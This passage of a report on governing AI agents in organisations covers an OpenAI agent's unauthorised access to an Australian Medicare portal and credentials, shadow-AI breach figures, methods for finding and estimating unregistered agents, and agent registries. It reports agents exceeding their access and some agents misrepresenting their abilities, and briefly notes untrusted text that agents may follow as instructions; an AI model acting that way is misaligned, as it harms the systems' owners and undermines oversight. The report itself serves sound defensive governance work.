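Those 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. For the first 55 days, nobody had noticed the incident. OpenAI found it only by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and test runs. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was visible enough that Hugging Face started its own investigation within days, but the Medicare portal kept working, and no one was looking for an intruder.

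For the other 29 days OpenAI knew that its own agent was responsible. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Then it wrote to a public mailbox. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, acknowledged that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. So nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and staff took four more days to confirm the problem. An organisation that discovers what its agent has done also needs to know whom to tell, and the recipient needs someone to read the messages.

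OpenAI could have stopped the agent in June but didn't know what the agent was doing. By August the agent presumably no longer existed. Services Australia could close the portal at any time, and did so 88 days after the agent got in.

The first account Services Australia received was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had no evidence the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September said the same. But OpenAI later stated that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. Still, Services Australia was rating the incident as low in impact while it depended heavily on OpenAI for the facts. The same review identified activity affecting three other Australian public bodies,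 though some of that involved only public information.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. One is a legal duty to report breaches and other harms caused by AI within a time limit that the government has not yet set. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to report before they have finished investigating.

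An ordinary firm has two advantages over OpenAI in such a case. The person who set up the agent usually works in the same building, and the firm can close its own accounts without negotiating with anyone. But OpenAI was able to find the Medicare incident two months later because it had kept searchable records of its agents' runs. The invented firm has no such records for the invoice agent, only the clerk's log entries and whatever the agent's supplier is willing to hand over.

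### Agents that staff install themselves

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computer and connect to accounts such as email and chat, is closer to the office problem. An employee who sets it up on a work laptop can create a shadow agent without buying anything or asking IT for help, and can give it access to anything she can reach herself.

There are few well-sourced public accounts of a company being harmed by an agent, OpenClaw or otherwise, that its own staff installed. One possible reason is that, as in the invoice example, the agent's actions are logged under an employee's name, so a firm may blame human error or a stolen password and never learn otherwise. Firms also have little reason to publicise an embarrassing internal mistake that affected no customers. But it is equally possible that most of these agents do small jobs and cause little harm. Public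 evidence is too thin to show which explanation matters more, and it includes few documented cases to support an argument for a registry based on widespread harm from OpenClaw.

### What breaches involving shadow AI cost

The most widely quoted figures on unapproved AI come from IBM, which sells security software and consulting. IBM analyses data that the Ponemon Institute collects each year from organisations that have had a data breach. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to cover shadow AI, roughly AI tools that employees use without approval. It drew on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, according to VentureBeat's *Shadow AI breaches cost $670K more, 97% of firms lack controls* (2025). Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches.

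Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of only $190,000 more than breaches overall, a difference of about 4%, although VentureBeat calls it nearly 16%. The $670,000 in VentureBeat's headline must therefore compare them with a narrower group, presumably breaches at organisations with little or no shadow AI. A firm that estimates its own exposure by adding $670,000 to the overall average overstates what IBM found.

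IBM's *What data leaders need to know* reports that attackers compromised customers' personal information in 65% of the breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 53% of the breaches overall.

IBM's next edition (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million per breach. Cybersecurity Dive reports from the same study that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the share a year earlier. These breaches also became more expensive on average, but the average cost of all breaches rose by 12%, so part of the increase in cost may have nothing to do with AI. The share of incidents could have risen because unapproved use grew, because investigators now know to look for it, or both.

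Neither edition shows that shadow AI causes breaches or makes them more expensive. An organisation that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install updates, keep poor logs and give people too much access, and any of these could raise the cost of a breach. Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the figures can't show whether shadow AI makes one more likely. According to Cybersecurity Dive, more than two-thirds of the organisations in the 2026 study had no governance processes to limit shadow AI.

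The category is also much broader than shadow agents. It includes cases where an employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot, which puts data at risk by sending it outside the company but involves no software acting on anything. Conversely, the invented firm's invoice agent misdirected $18,400 without exposing anyone's data, so its error would not count as a data breach.

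## Finding the agents already running and deciding what to do with them

The invented firm learned of its invoice agent only because a supplier complained about a missing payment. To find other agents before they cause trouble, it has to look for the traces they leave. An agent may appear in the records of the tool that built it, hold an account or a permission, run as a program on a laptop, connect to an AI service or show up on a bill. Sometimes the only trace is someone's memory of setting it up. Agents don't all leave the same trace, so the firm needs several methods.

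### Where agents leave traces

The quickest way to start is with the list that each agent-building platform keeps of its own agents. Microsoft's inventory combines several of these lists, covering agents built in Copilot Studio, in its developer platform Foundry and on some other companies' clouds. Simons describes a preview feature that copies in the agents a firm runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Such an inventory covers only the platforms connected to it, so it misses an agent that the marketing department built in another tool or one that a developer runs on their own server. It also includes drafts, demonstrations and agents that last ran a year ago, so the firm should check when each agent was last active before counting it as running.

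An agent needs access to work inside the firm's systems, so administrators can look for agents by listing the accounts that belong to software, the keys that programs use, and the outside apps that employees have allowed into their mail or files. The security team eventually found the invoice agent this way, among the apps connected to the clerk's mailbox. Most of the items listed are ordinary software, such as backup jobs and calendar apps, so someone has to ask what each one does. This review misses an agent that signs in with a person's password. In a survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 43% of respondents said they used or planned to use usernames and passwords for agents. An agent with its own username does appear as an account, though it may not be marked as an agent.

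Some agents run on employees' computers, where they can read files and run code without touching any cloud service the firm manages. Device-management tools can look for them by name. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that its tools would detect OpenClaw on Windows machines and block the common ways of running it, with coding agents such as Claude Code to follow. Rencore's *Microsoft Agent 365*, a software company's technical documentation, describes a "Shadow AI Agent" list that includes chatbots and local models as well as agents, so counting every entry as an agent would overstate how many the firm has. The list covers only devices that the firm manages, so it misses agents on personal laptops.

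Network records show which machines contact AI services. For finding unapproved technology in general, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends tools including network scanners and cloud access security brokers, which monitor connections between staff and outside cloud services. Scanners can do damage if misused, and TechRepublic's *UK's NCSC Publishes New Shadow IT Guidance* notes that a company should decide who may use them. Because most traffic is encrypted, the company usually sees the destination and volume but not the content. An employee asking a chatbot for a recipe can therefore look like an agent. Connections every few minutes throughout the night are a better sign of one. The records miss anything on a home connection, as well as agents inside purchased software, whose traffic runs between the supplier's servers and the AI company's.

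Purchasing records help with these supplier agents because they show which suppliers to ask. Subscriptions and expense claims can also reveal agents that a department bought for itself. But a free agent such as OpenClaw leaves no purchase record, and neither does a feature that a supplier adds to a product the firm already pays for. Some bills will be for chatbots or unused licences.

Asking staff is the only one of these methods likely to find an agent in someone's personal account on a personal laptop. The firm should ask the people who do the work, because executives may not know which tools they use. City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI* cites a study by Okta, an identity-management software vendor, in which 96% of UK executives believed they could see which AI tools people used, while 55% of UK knowledge workers used unapproved ones. The questions should be in words the staff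 would use themselves. The accounts clerk might answer no to "Do you operate any AI agents?" and yes to "Does anything do part of your job while you're away from your desk?" The second wording will also bring in spreadsheet macros and email rules, which take a few minutes each to rule out. The firm will get no answers from former employees or from some current ones. According to the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use*, people may regard using AI as cheating or worry about seeming lazy.

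The table applies the methods to five of the invented firm's agents.

| Agent | Where it leaves a trace | Where it leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, built on the firm's own platform | The platform's list, the agent's account | Staff machines |
| Invoice agent, connected to a clerk's mailbox | The mailbox's connected apps, the clerk | The platform's list |
| Coding agent on a developer's work laptop | Installed software, network traffic | Purchasing records, if it is free |
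| Recruitment agent inside purchased HR software | The supplier's contract, the product's administrator | Staff machines |
| Agent that drafts sales offers in an employee's personal account, on his own laptop | The employee | Everywhere else |

A firm with little time might start where others have found agents they didn't know about. In a second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the most common place was internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). Developer-created workflows and online business software with built-in automation each got 40%. These percentages partly reflect where security teams look, and few teams can search a salesman's own laptop.

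### Estimating how many agents nobody has found

After these searches, the firm still doesn't know how many agents it has missed. It can estimate the number by comparing the agents found by two different methods, as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

Suppose a review of accounts and app permissions finds 180 agents, and a staff survey finds 150. The two teams work separately and without consulting the registry. When they compare results, 90 agents are on both lists. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The review therefore found 90 of the 150 agents that staff reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of the whole fleet, then its 180 agents are 60% of the total, and the total is 300:

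estimated total = found by first method × found by second method / found by both = 180 × 150 / 90 = 300

The two lists together contain 180 + 150 − 90 = 240 different agents, which leaves about 60 that nobody has seen.

Going from 60% of the reported agents to 60% of the fleet assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an agent staff report is as likely as any other to turn up in the permissions review. This is rarely quite true. An agent that a whole department uses every day probably has proper accounts and many people who would mention it, while both searches may miss one that somebody connected for a single project and forgot.

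When both methods find the same easy agents, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. In a fleet of 300, for example, half the agents might be easy to find and half hard. If each method finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, each finds 150 agents. The overlap is 96 easy agents and 6 hard ones, so the formula gives 150 × 150 / 102, or about 221, which is 79 too few.

The estimate leaves out agents that neither method can detect. If the invented firm had another 100 agents in personal accounts whose users didn't report them, the counts would still be 180, 150 and 90, and the formula would still give 300 when the true number was 400.

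Other errors make the estimate too high. A scan of laptops and a platform's list of cloud agents would hardly overlap because they cover different agents, and a small overlap produces a large estimate. Missed matches also reduce the overlap. The staff survey may call an agent "the invoice helper" while the permissions review lists it under a string of digits. If the firm overlooked 10 of its 90 matches, the estimate would rise to about 338. The fleet should also stay roughly the same between the two searches, which is a reason to finish both before blocking anything.

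The firm can use the registry to check the independence assumption. If every agent were equally easy to find, the two methods together would probably miss a fifth of the fleet, including about 42 of the 210 registered agents. They found all 210, so registered agents are evidently easier to find, and the firm should repeat the calculation for the unregistered ones alone. If the permissions review found 18 of these and the survey found 15, with 3 on both lists, they found 30 different agents between them. The estimated total is then 18 × 15 / 3 = 90, which again leaves 60 unseen.

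The agreement is reassuring, but the second calculation depends on only three matches between the lists. With two matches the formula would give about 104 unseen agents, and with four about 39. The firm can reasonably plan on 60, as long as it remembers how much a single match could change the figure.

### Surveys of unknown agents

Published surveys can't replace this calculation, though companies that sell the remedy often quote them. Token Security and Strata Identity each paid for one of the Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys and helped write its questionnaire, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The figures in Pathlock's *Enterprises Are Handing AI Agents Financial Workflows* (2026) and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) also come from sellers of security software.

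| Survey | Who answered, and when | Main figure on unknown agents or inventories | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | Tools that find and control agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata Identity | 285 IT and security professionals, September and October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time registry or inventory | Identity management for people and agents |
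| Pathlock | 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers, May 2026 | 51% aren't confident they know all the agents in their systems | Security and controls for business software |
| Okta | More than 300 heads of information security, 2026 | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents | Identity management |

The meaning of the 82% figure has changed with repetition. The headline of the Alliance's press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the text below says that they discovered some in the past year. A firm that discovered an agent may since have registered it or switched it off. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) has the most careful wording, which is at least one agent or workflow that security or IT "did not previously know about". Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) adds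 that the agents were operating without governance oversight. This is a stronger claim, since a department may have approved and supervised an agent without telling the security team. The press release doesn't include the survey question, so the most careful wording is the safest to quote.

Even in that version, the figure counts organisations, not agents, so the invented firm would be among the 82% whether it had found one unknown agent or thirty. A firm that searches hard is also more likely to find something, so a high figure is partly a sign of diligence. The Alliance sees a contradiction between this figure and the 68% of respondents who were confident in their visibility. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half reported both confidence and a discovery. But a security chief who found two unknown agents in spring and dealt with them may have good reason to feel confident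 by winter. Confidence is harder to justify for the 41% who said they had made such discoveries several times.

The 21% from the Strata survey counts only firms whose lists update in real time. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), another 32% have records that don't, so about half have some kind of list. Another 32% plan to build one within a year, 8% have none and 9% are unsure. Many firms with a list keep it in more than one place, most often in their own database (60%) or in the system that manages logins (42%).

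Okta publishes the statement it asked people to rate, "I know where my agents are", but reports the answers as confidence in identifying all of a firm's agents, which is a much stronger claim. Pathlock is inconsistent about a different number. Its press release says that 23% of organisations have had an incident involving AI, while the summary of its *2026 AI Governance Gap Report* (2026) says "nearly one in five".

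All four companies benefit if the problem looks large, and people who answer surveys about agent security probably work where agents are already a concern. Still, most firms using agents have plausibly been surprised by at least one, which is enough reason to search. A firm can't learn from these surveys how many of its own agents are missing from its list, or whether those agents do anything dangerous.

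### What to do with an agent once it turns up

The invented firm must now decide what to do with the 30 unregistered agents in its inventory, and some of those decisions can't wait for a full review. Microsoft's *Triage Discovered Agents and Establish Ownership* sorts discovered agents into approved, pending review and blocked, and warns that blocking may disrupt people's work. A firm can limit the disruption by first assessing how much harm each agent could do.

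That depends on what the agent's access allows, which may be far more than it has done so far. The invoice agent filed invoices without trouble for weeks, but it could have edited bank details at any point. The Strata survey suggests a short list of warning signs, based on the actions firms require a person to approve: access to sensitive data (69%), changes to systems (68%), financial transactions (62%) and granting permissions (51%). If a newly found agent can do any of these without approval, the firm should contain it the same day.

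A team can contain an agent without switching it off. Taking away the invoice agent's right to edit supplier records would remove most of the danger and still let it file invoices. If the agent borrows a person's login, the team should disconnect it from the account instead. Microsoft's registry can also quarantine an agent, which Microsoft (2025) says stops it from connecting to other agents or to the organisation's resources. Before doing any of this, the team should copy the agent's settings and logs, because an outside service may delete them when the connection ends.

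Next, the team finds out who uses the agent. The person who built it may have moved on while a department still relies on its output. The team can check which account the agent runs under and ask the people who receive its emails or open its files. If nobody comes forward, the team can pause the agent and wait for a complaint. The pause has to last longer than the agent's longest working cycle, because a two-week pause could miss a job that runs only at the end of each quarter. The pause should also be easy to reverse, so the team disables the agent's keys first and deletes them later.

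The organisation then decides whether to admit, replace or retire the agent. An agent that does useful work within sensible limits goes through the deployment gate like any new one, and the registry records its owner and permissions. Months of running without a known accident are some evidence that it is safe, but weak evidence if nobody was checking. An agent that does useful work in an unsafe way needs a replacement. The invoice agent's replacement would have its own identity and no power to change bank details. For unapproved technology in general, NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) similarly advises moving the data onto platforms the organisation supports.

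Retiring an agent involves removing its keys and permissions as well as closing the program, because they keep working until somebody removes them. According to the Alliance's page for the Token survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 21% of organisations have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully.

Retiring an agent improves coverage nearly as much as admitting it. If the invented firm admitted all 30, it would have registered 240 of an estimated 300 agents, or 80%. If it retired all 30, it would have registered 210 of 270, or 78%. It therefore has little reason to admit a doubtful agent just to improve coverage.

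### Blocking everything or inviting people to report

Triage only covers agents the firm has found. For the estimated 60 it hasn't found, the firm could block every agent missing from the registry or announce a period in which anyone may report an agent without penalty.

Blocking works immediately wherever the firm has an enforcement point, and it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. It is the right response to software the firm knows is dangerous. But it stops useful work without warning, and it affects only agents that use systems the firm controls. An employee whose agent stops working on her office laptop can forward the files to herself and run the agent at home, where none of the technical methods would find it.

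The NCSC's 2023 guidance says that people usually adopt unapproved technology to get their work done, because the official tools are inadequate or requests take too long. It warns that if an organisation punishes those it catches, their colleagues will be reluctant to report what they use. The NCSC later published a post on shadow AI, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* dates to 7 September 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* reports the agency's view that simply banning AI tools is unlikely to work, and ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* reports that the agency wants organisations to learn why staff use such tools and to offer secure alternatives.

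This advice is sensible, but it is based on reasoning about why people break rules, and the 2023 guidance doesn't compare organisations that offered approved alternatives with those that didn't. The Token survey also gives some reason to doubt the advice, at least for agents. Many of the unknown agents turned up on language-model platforms and in business software with built-in automation, where the Alliance says legitimate adoption is growing fastest. A firm that gives everyone an approved tool for building agents may well get fewer unapproved tools but more unregistered agents. The approved tool helps most if it registers each agent when someone creates it.

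A firm could test this by giving the approved tool to half its departments in the first quarter and the rest in the second, and counting the new unapproved apps and unregistered agents in each group. With only a few departments the result would be rough, but it would be based on the firm's own staff.

A penalty-free period also has drawbacks. Dangerous agents keep running until someone reports them, and people who expect another amnesty next year have less reason to report now. And the firm can waive only its own penalties. It can agree not to discipline the clerk for connecting an agent to her mailbox, but if the agent has exposed customers' data, the firm may still have to tell a regulator.

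The two approaches work better in sequence. The invented firm could immediately block the few programs it knows are dangerous and give everyone else 30 days to report their agents. Staff who reported an agent would not be disciplined, but the firm could still contain the agent if it could move money. Deciding quickly on each report matters as much as protecting staff from discipline, since people who wait two months for an answer will tell their colleagues not to bother reporting. After the 30 days, the firm would start blocking unregistered agents from its systems, beginning with the payment and customer data systems. The deadline gives people a reason to come forward, and by then the firm should know about most of the useful agents that a sudden block would have broken.

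## What to record about each agent and how to admit it

When its 30-day reporting period ends, the invented firm has a list of useful agents to keep. Each one needs a registry entry, so the firm must first decide what counts as one agent.

### One entry for what?

The refund agent has one design, but on a busy day 12 copies of it run at once. Developers change it about three times a month. About 900 times a day, a customer sends photographs of a damaged item and the agent creates a helper agent that examines them and then stops. (The example and its figures are invented.) The firm could write an entry for the design, each version, each running copy or each helper agent.

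| One entry for each | Entries for the refund agent | What this choice costs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | The entry can't show that one copy has different access from the others |
| Running copy | 12 at the busiest time | Entries come and go with demand, too fast for anyone to review them |
| Version | 36 after a year | Reviewers see nearly the same entry three times a month and stop reading it |
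| Helper agent | About 27,000 a month | Software has to write the entries, so no person admits anything |

Microsoft's identity system, Entra, separates an agent's design from the individual agent. A firm creates agent identities from a parent definition called a blueprint, and they can inherit permissions from it. An administrator can disable one identity or, according to Microsoft, disable the blueprint to block every identity created from it and prevent new ones. Microsoft's registration record has separate fields for the blueprint and the identity, so one entry can point to both.

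Suppose the firm uses the refund agent's blueprint to create a second agent for trade customers, who place larger orders, and lets it pay up to $1,000 without approval. If the trade agent starts overpaying, the firm can switch it off and keep paying household refunds. If both agents have the same fault, the firm can stop both by disabling the blueprint. If the registry had only one entry for the blueprint, that entry would have to list both limits, and nobody could tell from it which limit applied to a particular request.

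The invented firm therefore writes one entry for each combination of design, permissions and owner. The 12 copies of the household refund agent share an entry, and the trade agent has its own. Each entry has a field for the version.

A parent agent's entry also covers any helper agent that has no more access than the parent and stops when the parent's task ends. Any other helper needs its own entry. The drawback of sharing an entry is that the payment log shows the parent's identity for both agents. If a refund goes wrong because the helper misread a photograph, responders will need the agent's own records to find the cause.

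### The minimum record

A useful entry needs eight fields. The table fills them in for the household refund agent and gives the decision that each one serves.

| Field | The refund agent's entry | Decision at the deployment gate | Decision at the action gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "refund-household", the account it uses for both tools | Which account receives access | Which entry a request belongs to |
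| Purpose | Pays refunds for damaged, missing or late goods, to the original payment method, on orders up to 90 days old | Whether the agent's access fits its job | Whether an unusual request is part of that job |
| Owner and backup | The manager of the refunds team, and her deputy | Who answers for the agent | Whom to ask about an unusual request, and who can stop the agent |
| Tools and data | Order lookup (read only) and refund payments; sees names, orders and complaints but no card numbers | How much harm the agent could do | Which requests to refuse without asking anyone |
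| Actions needing approval | Refunds above $200 | Whether the limits are strict enough | Which requests to hold |
| Version | 14, with its model, instructions and list of tools | Which version the reviewer tested | Whether that version is the one making the request |
| State | Approved on 4 May | Whether the agent may go into use | Whether to consider the request at all |
| Expiry date | 4 November | When to review the agent again | When to stop accepting its requests |

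When the agent requests a refund of $350, the gate uses the agent's identity to find its entry and checks that the approval is current. The amount is above $200, so the request goes to the refunds team. If the same account asks for 4,000 customer email addresses, the gate can refuse immediately because the list of tools and data doesn't cover that.

The tool would allow a refund on a 120-day-old order, but the purpose field limits the agent to orders up to 90 days old, so the clerk who sees the request knows something is wrong. If the field contained only "handles customer refunds", almost any refund would fit.

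Commercial products require much less. In a test version of Microsoft's programming interface, an agent's registration record must have a display name and either an owner or an application that manages the agent. The documented fields include no approval state or expiry date. HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, the documentation for a feature of its Vault software, lists both the owner and the description as optional.

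AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August. The record structure in AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* requires a name and a type and allows free-form metadata. It shows no dedicated owner field, but customers can add one. InfoQ (2026) reports that Zuora, a software company with 50 agents, uses standard metadata to record ownership consistently. The PRA's inventory of trading algorithms, which lists approval dates, status and scope of approval, is closer to the table above than any of these records.

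An expiry date in a list only works if some system enforces it. Microsoft lets a firm attach the date to the access itself, by giving an agent a bundle of permissions, which Microsoft calls an access package, for a limited time. Before the time is up, Microsoft notifies the agent's sponsor, who can request an extension. The request starts a new approval. If nobody requests an extension, the agent loses those permissions.

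The entry should record where the agent's keys are stored, but never the keys themselves. AWS warns that tool descriptions may include internal addresses or technical details that would help an attacker, and that not everyone who can search a registry should be able to add to it.

### From draft to approved

AWS's registry moves a record through draft, pending approval, and then approved or rejected. *Concepts and terminology* calls the person who submits a record the publisher and the person who decides on it the curator. The registry sends out a notice when someone submits a record, and the firm connects that notice to whatever review it already has, since the registry doesn't come with a review process. AWS recommends at least a check for duplicates, a security scan and a sign-off by a person.

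The refund agent's developer begins with a draft entry. At this stage the agent can use only a copy of the order system and a payment system that moves no money. The developer fills in the eight fields and submits the entry.

A reviewer from outside the refunds team runs the agent on 300 old complaints. In four cases the customer wrote twice about the same kettle and the agent paid twice. The reviewer rejects the entry and records why. The developer adds a check for earlier refunds, and the second review finds no double payments. The firm marks the entry as approved and gives the agent access to the live systems. (The test and its results are invented.)

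Live access has to come last. If the developer had connected the agent to the real payment system in the first week, the rejection would have changed only the agent's status in the registry, and the agent would have kept paying people twice. The firm also has to make sure the publisher and the reviewer are different people, because AWS lets the same administrator create and approve a record.

Test results provide little information about access the agent didn't use during the test. AWS acknowledges that curators currently have only the information the publisher provides. The reviewer should therefore compare the entry with the actual permissions of the agent's account. If that account can also edit supplier records, the entry is wrong, even if the agent never accessed a supplier record in 300 trials.

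*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that would give reviewers better evidence. A claim about what an agent can do would link to a test of one specific version, with the settings and results, so that other people could rerun it. Each agent would also have to declare what it may access, such as files, networks and tools, so that software could flag an agent with too many permissions before anyone adopts it.

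So far they have tested only discovery, which is whether a search finds the right agent for a job. They used 24 requests and eight agents, in four pairs with overlapping skills. A search that matched both keywords and meaning ranked the right agent first for 20 of the 24 requests (83%). When the system also interviewed the leading candidates about their abilities, the right agent was in the top three slightly more often but came first only about 74% of the time. Each search also took 101 seconds instead of about half a second.

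The fall from 83% to 74% may be chance, since with 24 requests it amounts to two or three answers. But Pautsch and colleagues also report that some agents misrepresented their abilities, so reviewers have reason not to rely on an agent's description of itself. The paper leaves it to later work to test whether such a registry would keep out impostors or agents with excessive permissions.

### Suspended and retired agents

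An approved agent may have to stop for a while. AWS's published lifecycle has no state for this. It goes from approved to deprecated, and a deprecated record no longer appears in searches. The invented firm adds "suspended" for an agent that someone has paused while investigating a fault. An administrator who sees this state knows not to switch the agent back on just because a department complains that it has stopped.

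When the firm retires an agent, it removes the agent's keys and permissions but keeps its registry entry. A customer may dispute a refund months later, and the payment log will show only the identity "refund-household". Without the old entry, nobody could look up what that agent was allowed to do or who answered for it. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't reuse the name for a new agent.

AgentHub's prototype keeps this history in a log, adding a line with the time and reason for every change of state and never overwriting earlier lines. It also distinguishes retired agents from revoked ones. Another team that wanted to reuse the refund agent's design could then tell whether the firm had retired it when a better one came along or revoked it after a serious fault.

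### Changes that reopen approval

Approval covers the version of the agent that the reviewer saw. The refund agent changes three times a month, so it may be quite different by summer. The firm needs a list of the changes that send an entry back for review.

| Change | Example for the refund agent | Why someone should look again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It can now send emails | It can make a kind of mistake that the tests didn't cover |
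| New model | The developers switch to a cheaper model | The test results belong to the old model |
| New data source | It reads messages from a public complaints site | Strangers can write text there that the model may follow as instructions |
| New purpose | It also offers goodwill payments | The old limits were set for a different job |
| Fewer approvals | The limit rises from $200 to $500 | More payments go out before a person sees them |
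| New helper agent | A helper can contact the courier | The helper has access that its parent lacks |

A new owner has to accept the role, but the design doesn't need another review if nothing else has changed. Other changes, such as a politer greeting, can go ahead without approval.

Changes to the instructions are the hardest to classify, because one sentence can alter an agent's behaviour as much as adding a new tool can. The firm could rerun the 300 complaints automatically after every such change and call in a reviewer only if the results differ or the change affects what the agent is allowed to do.

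The list also has to keep the reviewers' workload manageable. Suppose the firm's 210 registered agents each change four times a year on average. Reviewing every change would mean 840 reviews a year, or about 16 a week. If a quarter of the changes are on the list, that falls to 210, or about four a week.

Expiry dates add more. Renewing all 210 entries every six months would take another 420 reviews a year. If only the 40 agents that can move money or change important systems expire after six months, and the other 170 after a year, the firm needs 250. (These figures are invented as well.)

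### Changes that nobody submits

A list of triggers works only when someone notices the change, and Microsoft's blueprints show one way to miss it. A firm can let agents inherit only the permissions it has listed, or all the permissions the blueprint is allowed to pass on for a particular application. With the second setting, any permission somebody later adds to the blueprint goes automatically to the agents created from it, so the refund agent could get new access without anyone opening its entry. Microsoft recommends starting with a short explicit list, and the firm should treat any change to a blueprint as a change to every agent under it.

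Tools can change too. Many agents reach their tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. AWS's registry can copy the list of tools from such a server, and AWS's *Key capabilities* says that updating a record this way creates a new revision. But Caylent's *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry* says that somebody has to start the update. Until then, the server may offer a tool that the registry doesn't list. Caylent helped launch the registry and sells help with installing it, so it benefits if readers think they need that help, but the limits it describes are specific and easy to check.

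Even a change that somebody submits can take effect before it is approved. Caylent explains that the old revision of an approved AWS record stays visible until a curator approves the new one. This is convenient for people who depend on the agent, but the developers may already have deployed the new version. Anyone who looks up the agent then sees the tools and limits of version 14 while version 15 is paying refunds. The firm can prevent this by making its release process wait for the approval.

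AgentHub suggests a way to detect such differences. Its prototype stores each version's description under a hash, a short code that is calculated from the contents and changes whenever they do. The invented firm could calculate a hash from the refund agent's model name, instructions and list of tools when it approves a version, then recalculate it every night from the running agent. If the codes differ, someone has changed the agent since the review.

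This wouldn't catch every change. If a supplier improves a model but keeps its name, the hash stays the same. The firm can ask suppliers to announce such changes, or pay for a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It can also rerun its tests periodically, which may reveal unannounced changes.

### AWS Agent Registry

In AWS's agent registry, approval determines which records people and programs can find when they search, but it doesn't stop unapproved agents from running. AWS describes the product as a "catalog and discovery layer", and Caylent says it "only handles discovery, not invocation". The agents run elsewhere, so a firm has to control separately who may call them.

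An agent with a draft or rejected record can therefore keep running. AWS relies on this in a feature that lets the registry detect agents already running on AgentCore, its agent hosting service, and add them as drafts for someone to review. If the invented firm rejected one of those drafts, developers searching the registry wouldn't find the agent, but its current users would notice no difference. AWS says it intends to add central enforcement when someone calls an agent, to connect "approved for use" with "used as approved".

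Detection is still useful, because a team no longer has to report an agent for the registry to list it. It currently covers agents and tool servers on AgentCore, and AWS plans to extend it to its other services and then to agents outside AWS. It would not have found the invoice agent in the clerk's mailbox.

By default a curator has to approve each record, but a firm can turn on an AWS setting called APPROVE_ALL, which approves every record on submission. AWS recommends automatic approval for development environments, where people are still experimenting. In its guide to concepts, AWS also tells users they can trust that everything they find in the registry has been reviewed, which is untrue when APPROVE_ALL is on.

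APPROVE_ALL is the only automatic rule, so the setting can't approve harmless agents and hold the rest. A firm that wants to treat them differently can connect its own review software, which would approve an agent that only summarises meetings and send the refund agent to a person. The firm can also run one registry with automatic approval for experiments and another without it for live agents.

### HashiCorp Vault

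Vault stores passwords and keys and gives them to the programs that are allowed to use them, so it is much closer than a catalogue to the point where an agent gets access. HashiCorp first offered Vault's agent features to selected customers, and its *Advancing AI agent security in Vault* then announced a public preview for everyone with the paid Enterprise edition.

A record in Vault's agent registry can carry a ceiling, which is a limit on what the agent may do when it acts on behalf of someone else. In such a request, Vault checks the policies of the person the agent is acting for and then the agent's ceiling, and refuses unless both allow it:

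access when acting for someone = what that person may do, and the ceiling also allows

A HashiCorp announcement adds the agent's own policies as a third condition, but the documentation of the ceiling omits it. A firm should test which description fits its installation.

The ceiling has no effect when the agent acts for itself. HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* explains that a separate baseline policy then determines what the agent may do. In the next table, the refund agent requests the keys to three systems from Vault. Its developer once gave it access to supplier records for a test and forgot to revoke that access.

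| Key requested | Clerk's policy | Agent's ceiling | Acting for the clerk | Agent's baseline policy | Acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order system | Allows | Allows | Gets the key | Allows | Gets the key |
| Payment system | Allows | Allows | Gets the key | Allows | Gets the key |
| Supplier records | Allows | Forbids | Refused | Allows | Gets the key |

The reviewer has to read both policies. The refund agent starts work when a customer's message arrives, usually with no clerk involved, so the last column is the relevant one most of the time. A reviewer who checked only the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the agent can't get into the supplier records.

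Agents without a registry record are a bigger problem, because Vault treats an identity without a record as a non-agent client and doesn't apply its agent rules. If a developer gives a new agent an ordinary Vault identity and never registers it, the agent can do whatever that identity's policies allow.

A ceiling can only take access away, so developers gain nothing by registering an agent, and its requests may fail as a result. To get agents registered anyway, the firm could refuse to give a new program any identity until someone states whether it is an agent, though this would still depend on honest answers.

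### Microsoft Agent 365

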